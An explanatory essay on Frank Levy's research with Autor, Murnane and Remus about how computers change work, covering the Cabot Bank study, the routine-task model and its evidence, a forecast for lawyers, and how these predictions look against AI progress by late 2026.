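The same technology had led to narrower jobs on one floor and broader jobs on the other. This was partly because of the work itself. Removing staples doesn't help a clerk find an error in a deposit, but a clerk who has just stopped a payment can expect an overdraft problem on the same account. Managers also made different choices, following the equipment vendor's plan downstairs and redesigning the work with the clerks upstairs. Some other banks installed the same technology but kept their exceptions jobs narrow.

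These choices affected the demand for educated workers. Supervisors upstairs found it hard to teach clerks to see how one problem with an account might lead to another. They began asking applicants to describe problems they had solved, and for the first time the department recruited college graduates. If the managers had kept the old jobs, imaging would still have reduced the work available to high school graduates, but the bank would have had less reason to hire college graduates.

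It is also easy to give computers too much credit for the staff reductions. Reorganization accounted for 120 of the 180 positions saved upstairs, and it did not require the new cameras. When Autor and colleagues asked why the bank had not reorganized in the 1980s, managers said they had been busy absorbing other banks. The approach of imaging may have prompted the change. National statistics, though, would show only that Cabot bought computers and then employed fewer high school graduates.

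A study of one bank cannot show how often managers broaden jobs or which design works better in the long run, and Autor and colleagues said it was too early to tell whether competition would favor one design. Cabot was also unusual because it was among the first banks to use imaging and was growing fast enough to cut jobs without layoffs. A shrinking bank might have treated its clerks very differently. The productivity figures came from Cabot's managers, and the study did not follow the people who left. Autor, Levy and Murnane needed national data to find out whether computers were changing work in the same way across the country, and they used such data in their 2003 paper.

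## Routine tasks, and what Levy expected of artificial intelligence

To study the whole country, Autor, Levy and Murnane needed a description of what computers do that would apply to any job. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), they called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if nobody understands its rules well enough to write them as a program. People do many nonroutine tasks without being able to explain how, a point they took from the philosopher Michael Polanyi.

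A task is routine if a programmer can write down its rules, even if people need training to do it, as they do for bookkeeping. Driving through city traffic was nonroutine in 2003, though most adults could do it, because nobody could state the rules by which a driver turns what he sees into movements of the wheel. Autor and colleagues also gave reading the scrawl on a personal check as an example of a nonroutine task, but that example was already doubtful, since the software at Cabot Bank could read the amounts on more than half of checks by 1999.

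Levy and his coauthors expected computers to substitute for people in routine tasks, whether mental (bookkeeping) or manual (fitting a windshield on an assembly line). Computers would complement people in nonroutine mental work, such as managing or making legal arguments, because that work uses information that computers make cheaper. They expected little effect on nonroutine manual work, such as driving or cleaning.

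### The model

Autor and colleagues put the argument into one equation:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) · L_N^β

Q is output, L_R is routine labor, L_N is nonroutine labor, and C is computer capital, measured by how much routine work it does. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much nonroutine work matters in production. The equation adds L_R and C, so an employer doesn't care whether a person or a computer does the routine work, and the routine wage must equal the price of computer capital. The equation multiplies the routine and nonroutine parts, so more routine work makes each hour of nonroutine work more productive.

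If β = 1/2 and workers earn what they add to output, a unit of routine work earns ½√(L_N/R) and a unit of nonroutine work earns ½√(R/L_N), where R is all routine work, L_R + C. The product of these wages is always ¼, so when one halves, the other doubles. If the price of computer capital halves, the routine wage also halves, and employers buy computers until there is four times as much routine work as before for each unit of nonroutine work. If both kinds of work paid $20 an hour before, routine work now pays $10 and nonroutine work $40.

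Some people then change jobs. A worker who is half as productive at nonroutine work as at routine work used to earn $20 in a routine job. She can now earn $10 there or half of $40 in a nonroutine job, so she moves and still earns $20. A worker who is only a fifth as productive at nonroutine work would earn $8 by moving, so he stays and his pay falls to $10. Autor and colleagues thought college graduates had the advantage in nonroutine work, so cheaper computers could widen the pay gap between graduates and everyone else.

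The model leaves out nonroutine manual work and the cost of retraining. It also includes computers, C, only as a substitute for routine labor. If computers could do nonroutine work too, C would also have to appear alongside L_N, and cheaper computers would no longer reliably raise nonroutine pay.

### The evidence from 1960 to 1998

Autor and colleagues needed to know what people did at work as well as their job titles. They used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, for which Labor Department examiners had observed workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 scales. They matched the ratings to census and survey data on employment in 140 industries, and rescaled them so that the average worker in 1960 scored 50. This table shows how the average changed between 1970 and 1998 as people moved between occupations:

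| Type of task | Rating used to measure it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine interactive | Directing, controlling and planning activities | +11.5 |
| Nonroutine analytic | Mathematics required | +6.8 |
| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | −4.3 |
| Routine cognitive | Working to set limits, tolerances or standards | −8.7 |

The timing fits the theory. Both kinds of routine work increased during the 1960s, and Autor and colleagues found no significant link between changes in an industry's tasks in that decade and its later use of computers. From the 1970s on, the industries that computerized fastest generally moved furthest from routine work. Tasks also changed among workers with the same education and within occupations, so the growing number of graduates could not fully explain the shift. According to a government handbook, many secretaries, like Autor's assistant, had moved beyond typing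 and filing by 2000 and were training new staff and doing research on the Internet.

Autor and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the model could explain 60 percent of the shift in demand toward college-educated labor between 1970 and 1998. In their detailed estimates, computer-related movement between occupations explains 20 to 25 percent of the shift over the whole period. Adding changes within occupations, and looking only at the years after 1980, raises the figure to between 60 and 90 percent. They called the exercise illustrative, partly because it treats computers as the cause, although firms choose their computers and their tasks together.

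The ratings are a weaker point, since finger dexterity, which surgeons also need, is an odd measure of routine work. When Autor and colleagues combined several ratings for each type of task, most of the pattern remained, but the link between computers and the decline of routine cognitive work was statistically significant only in the 1990s.

Bessen (2015), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, objected to inferring job losses from the automation of tasks. Using detailed occupational data since 1980, he found that employment grew faster in occupations that used computers more, including highly routine ones. Cash machines took over much of a bank teller's work, yet the number of full-time equivalent tellers grew by 2 percent a year after 2000, because the machines had made branches cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Bessen also found that work shifted to computer-using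 occupations from others in the same industry, so computer use had almost no net effect on total employment.

Levy's own work partly answers this objection. Levy and Murnane (2013), in *Dancing with Robots*, had already found that the number of tellers rose by 8 percent from 1990 to 2011, while total employment rose by 18 percent. The two results differ partly because bank employment fell in the 1990s, before Bessen's count of tellers begins. Remus and Levy (2017), in *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, accepted that cheaper branches had increased the number of tellers for a time. In Bessen's account, tellers also spent less time handling cash and more time selling, as the 2003 theory would predict. His objection therefore does little to weaken the theory as an account of tasks, but it is a good reason not to use the theory to predict which jobs will disappear.

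### Expert thinking and complex communication

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), Levy and Murnane used the theory to advise people on what to learn. They divided well-paid human work into expert thinking and complex communication. Expert thinking means solving new problems that have no routine solution. Complex communication means persuading, explaining or otherwise conveying a particular interpretation of information.

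Levy and Murnane began with a 1964 warning to President Johnson, from a committee including the chemist Linus Pauling, that computers would cause mass unemployment. They thought the committee had wrongly assumed that computers would soon process information in all the ways people do. They expected the boundary between human and computer work to keep shifting in favor of expert thinking and complex communication. They made this prediction without the qualifications that Autor and colleagues had attached to their account of computers' limits.

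The book's best-known example is a driver turning left across traffic. In *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands*, a paper adapted from the book, Levy and Murnane (2005) described a truck driver who has to process what he sees and hears from the street and what he feels through the brake pedal and steering wheel. They thought it unlikely that anyone could determine the rules for processing this information, even if a computer could receive all of it. They grouped the left turn with writing a legal brief, as tasks that "at least today" nobody could express in rules.

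By then they had a broader idea of a rule. An airport kiosk uses deductive rules, such as checking whether the name on a credit card matches a reservation. The software that took over mortgage underwriting uses inductive rules, which are equations estimated from past cases. Fannie Mae, the mortgage finance company, based its equation on 14 items in each application. Neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) also produce inductive rules. In 2003 Autor and colleagues had mentioned neural networks only in a footnote, as a technology that had so far played little part in computerization.

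In 2013 Levy and Murnane again used driving to show what computers lacked. A driver who sees a ball roll into the street brakes because a child may be following it, while a collision detector registers a small, harmless object. Google was already testing a self-driving car, but it used hand-edited maps of a limited number of roads and had a human driver for emergencies. Levy and Murnane thought the maps simplified the task by adding structure, as a factory does by putting every windshield in a fixed position. They predicted that "for the foreseeable future" the main problem would be educating people for the work computers could not do, and that mass unemployment would not occur.

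### Depth, breadth and the news media

From 2012 to 2015, Levy helped organize a seminar series that brought economists together with computer scientists from MIT. Some ideas from the series went into an essay for the magazine *Pacific Standard*. In *The Future of Work*, Levy distinguished the depth of AI, meaning how far it matches or exceeds human intelligence, from its breadth, meaning how widely software of existing quality spreads through workplaces.

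The depth of computers' abilities did not worry Levy much. In his view, computers could solve structured problems but could not, as people could, move easily from one problem to a related one or draw correct conclusions from very little data. He wrote that all-encompassing AI would not concern him until computers had this flexibility.

Levy did worry about how widely computers could replace workers, because many middle-skilled jobs require less than full human conversation. In a radiology department, for example, someone listened to the radiologist's dictated report and chose the codes for billing Medicare. The vocabulary was small, the links between words and codes were mostly fixed, and a speech recognition company already sold software for the job. Levy thought that losing more jobs like this, to computers or to offshoring, could cause serious dislocation even if AI did not improve.

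His third subject was news coverage, which he called "wildly excessive". Productivity had grown weakly for more than a decade, yet reporters described a new industrial revolution. They also blamed computers for the decline of the middle class, although family incomes had mostly stagnated since the 1970s, when computers mattered little. He objected mainly to the coverage's political effect. People who believe that robots have already determined the future of work see education policy, minimum wages and overtime rules as pointless, and low pay and high inequality as unavoidable.

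In *Computers and Populism* (2018), Levy expected that self-driving long-distance trucks, automated customer service and industrial robots would each eliminate a modest but visible number of jobs within five to seven years. He thought a populist politician could use these losses to set truck drivers and call center workers against an educated elite.

### A forecast for lawyers

Levy's most precise forecast is his study with Dana Remus, a law professor at the University of North Carolina. Other writers were predicting the end of the legal profession without knowing how lawyers spent their time. Remus and Levy obtained invoices that law firms had sent to corporate clients from 2012 to early 2015, and sorted the billed hours into 13 tasks. They spent 18 months interviewing lawyers, computer scientists and software developers, then judged how strongly current and near-term software would affect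 each task. The table uses their figures for firms with more than 1,000 lawyers. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Effect of software | Main tasks | Share of hours | Assumed cut | Reduction in total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Reviewing documents for lawsuits | 4.1% | 85% | 3.5% |
| Moderate | Legal analysis and strategy, drafting, research | 39.7% | 19% | 7.5% |
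| Light | Legal writing, court appearances, advising clients, negotiation | 56.0% | 5% | 2.8% |

These add up to nearly 14 percent. Remus and Levy applied the cuts to hours billed in 2014 and reported 13 percent. They assumed firms would take five years to adopt the software, so the loss would be about 2.5 percent a year if the amount of legal work stayed the same.

The shares of hours are better evidence than the cuts. Remus and Levy took the 19 percent from the study of Cabot Bank's exceptions clerks and the 5 percent from a study of doctors using electronic medical records. Neither group does much that resembles legal strategy. But the invoices were evidence against the common belief that software was eliminating junior lawyers' jobs. Even lawyers in their first two years spent only 8.5 percent of their billed time reviewing documents for lawsuits, and they spent a larger share than partners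 did on investigating facts, which often means interviewing people.

In a *New York Times* article that Harvard Medical School quoted, Levy concluded that it was "only rarely the case" that automating one part of a job eliminated the rest. He was less confident about the distant future, and in an interview with Murphy, a legal journalist, he declined to guess how AI would have changed the law in 50 years.

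### The forecasts in late 2026

All of these statements predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Some described what computers could do at the time, so later progress cannot make them wrong, but the predictions are easier to test.

Left turns remained difficult for years. Electronic Design's *No left turn for autonomous vehicles?* (2017) reported that John Leonard, an MIT specialist in self-driving vehicles, still put them near the top of his list of challenges. But Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, has sold the public rides in driverless cars since 2020. Levy and Murnane had good reason to classify driving as human work in 2005, and they marked the classification as temporary. But they were wrong to think the rules were unlikely to be found. Engineers trained much of the software on examples instead of writing down everything a driver knows. Waymo has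 also relied on detailed maps, which supports Levy and Murnane's point about adding structure.

AI has also moved into expert thinking. In 2003 Autor and colleagues wrote, fairly, that very few programs could "at present" draw inferences, solve novel problems or make persuasive arguments. As of late 2026, AI models do all three. They write working software and have proved theorems that mathematicians could not, without anyone supplying rules for the solution. Future of Work Hub's *The Future of Work 2015* (2015) reported Levy's view that machine learning was much worse at legal memos than at structured tasks, because a persuasive memo may need a novel argument. Current models can draft such memos, though a lawyer still has to check them.

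In *The New Division of Labor*, Levy and Murnane predicted that computers would keep making expert thinking and complex communication more valuable because computers could not do them. The prediction has a serious problem once a model can do part of that work, because the pay for that part can't stay far above what the model costs. People may still earn more by using AI for the parts it does well and concentrating on the rest, but the 2003 equation no longer guarantees that they will.

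One could defend the theory by saying that these tasks were always routine, as Remus and Levy nearly did in 2017. They argued that if a statistical model can predict a judge's decisions, the judge must be following a consistent procedure, even if he does not know it and does not experience his work as routine. By that definition, any task a machine learns to do was already routine. The theory can then never be wrong about what computers can do, but students cannot use it to decide which skills to avoid. The 2003 definition is more useful because predictions based on it can turn out to be wrong.

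Levy's lack of concern about depth also looks mistaken now, though he stated what would change his mind. Current models move between law, programming and mathematics without separate training for each, which is much of what he meant by flexibility. They still need to learn from far more text than any person could read.

The lawyers study covered roughly the decade after 2017, which is nearly over. Its 13 percent estimate was for the software of its time and is too low for what AI could now do. If current models halved the time lawyers spend on the moderately affected tasks and on legal writing, with the other cuts unchanged, the same calculation would give a reduction of about 31 percent. Actual hours could fall by much less, since firms adopt software slowly and cheaper legal work may attract more clients.

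Levy's prediction that computers would not cause mass unemployment has held up so far. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) found that unemployment had risen less in occupations more exposed to AI, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*. Their survey is too small to give reliable results for narrow age groups, so it could miss harm to people just starting out. Iscenko and Millet (2026), also described by Brookings, found that job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations. But the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and they thought rising interest rates were a better explanation. In July 2026 Autor told *The Guardian* that many people had noticed the world was not changing as fast as they had predicted, according to MIT SHASS's *The AI jobs apocalypse probably isn’t coming anytime soon* (2026).

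Levy and Murnane expected employment to survive because there would be plenty of work that computers could not do. That explanation is weaker now, and slow adoption may account for more of why employment has survived. ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) describes research that found AI could succeed at most of the tasks studied 80 to 95 percent of the time by 2029, with minimally sufficient quality. The researchers expected the rise to be gradual, giving workers time to adapt. If they are right, employment figures from 2025 and 2026 are too early to show whether Levy's prediction will last.
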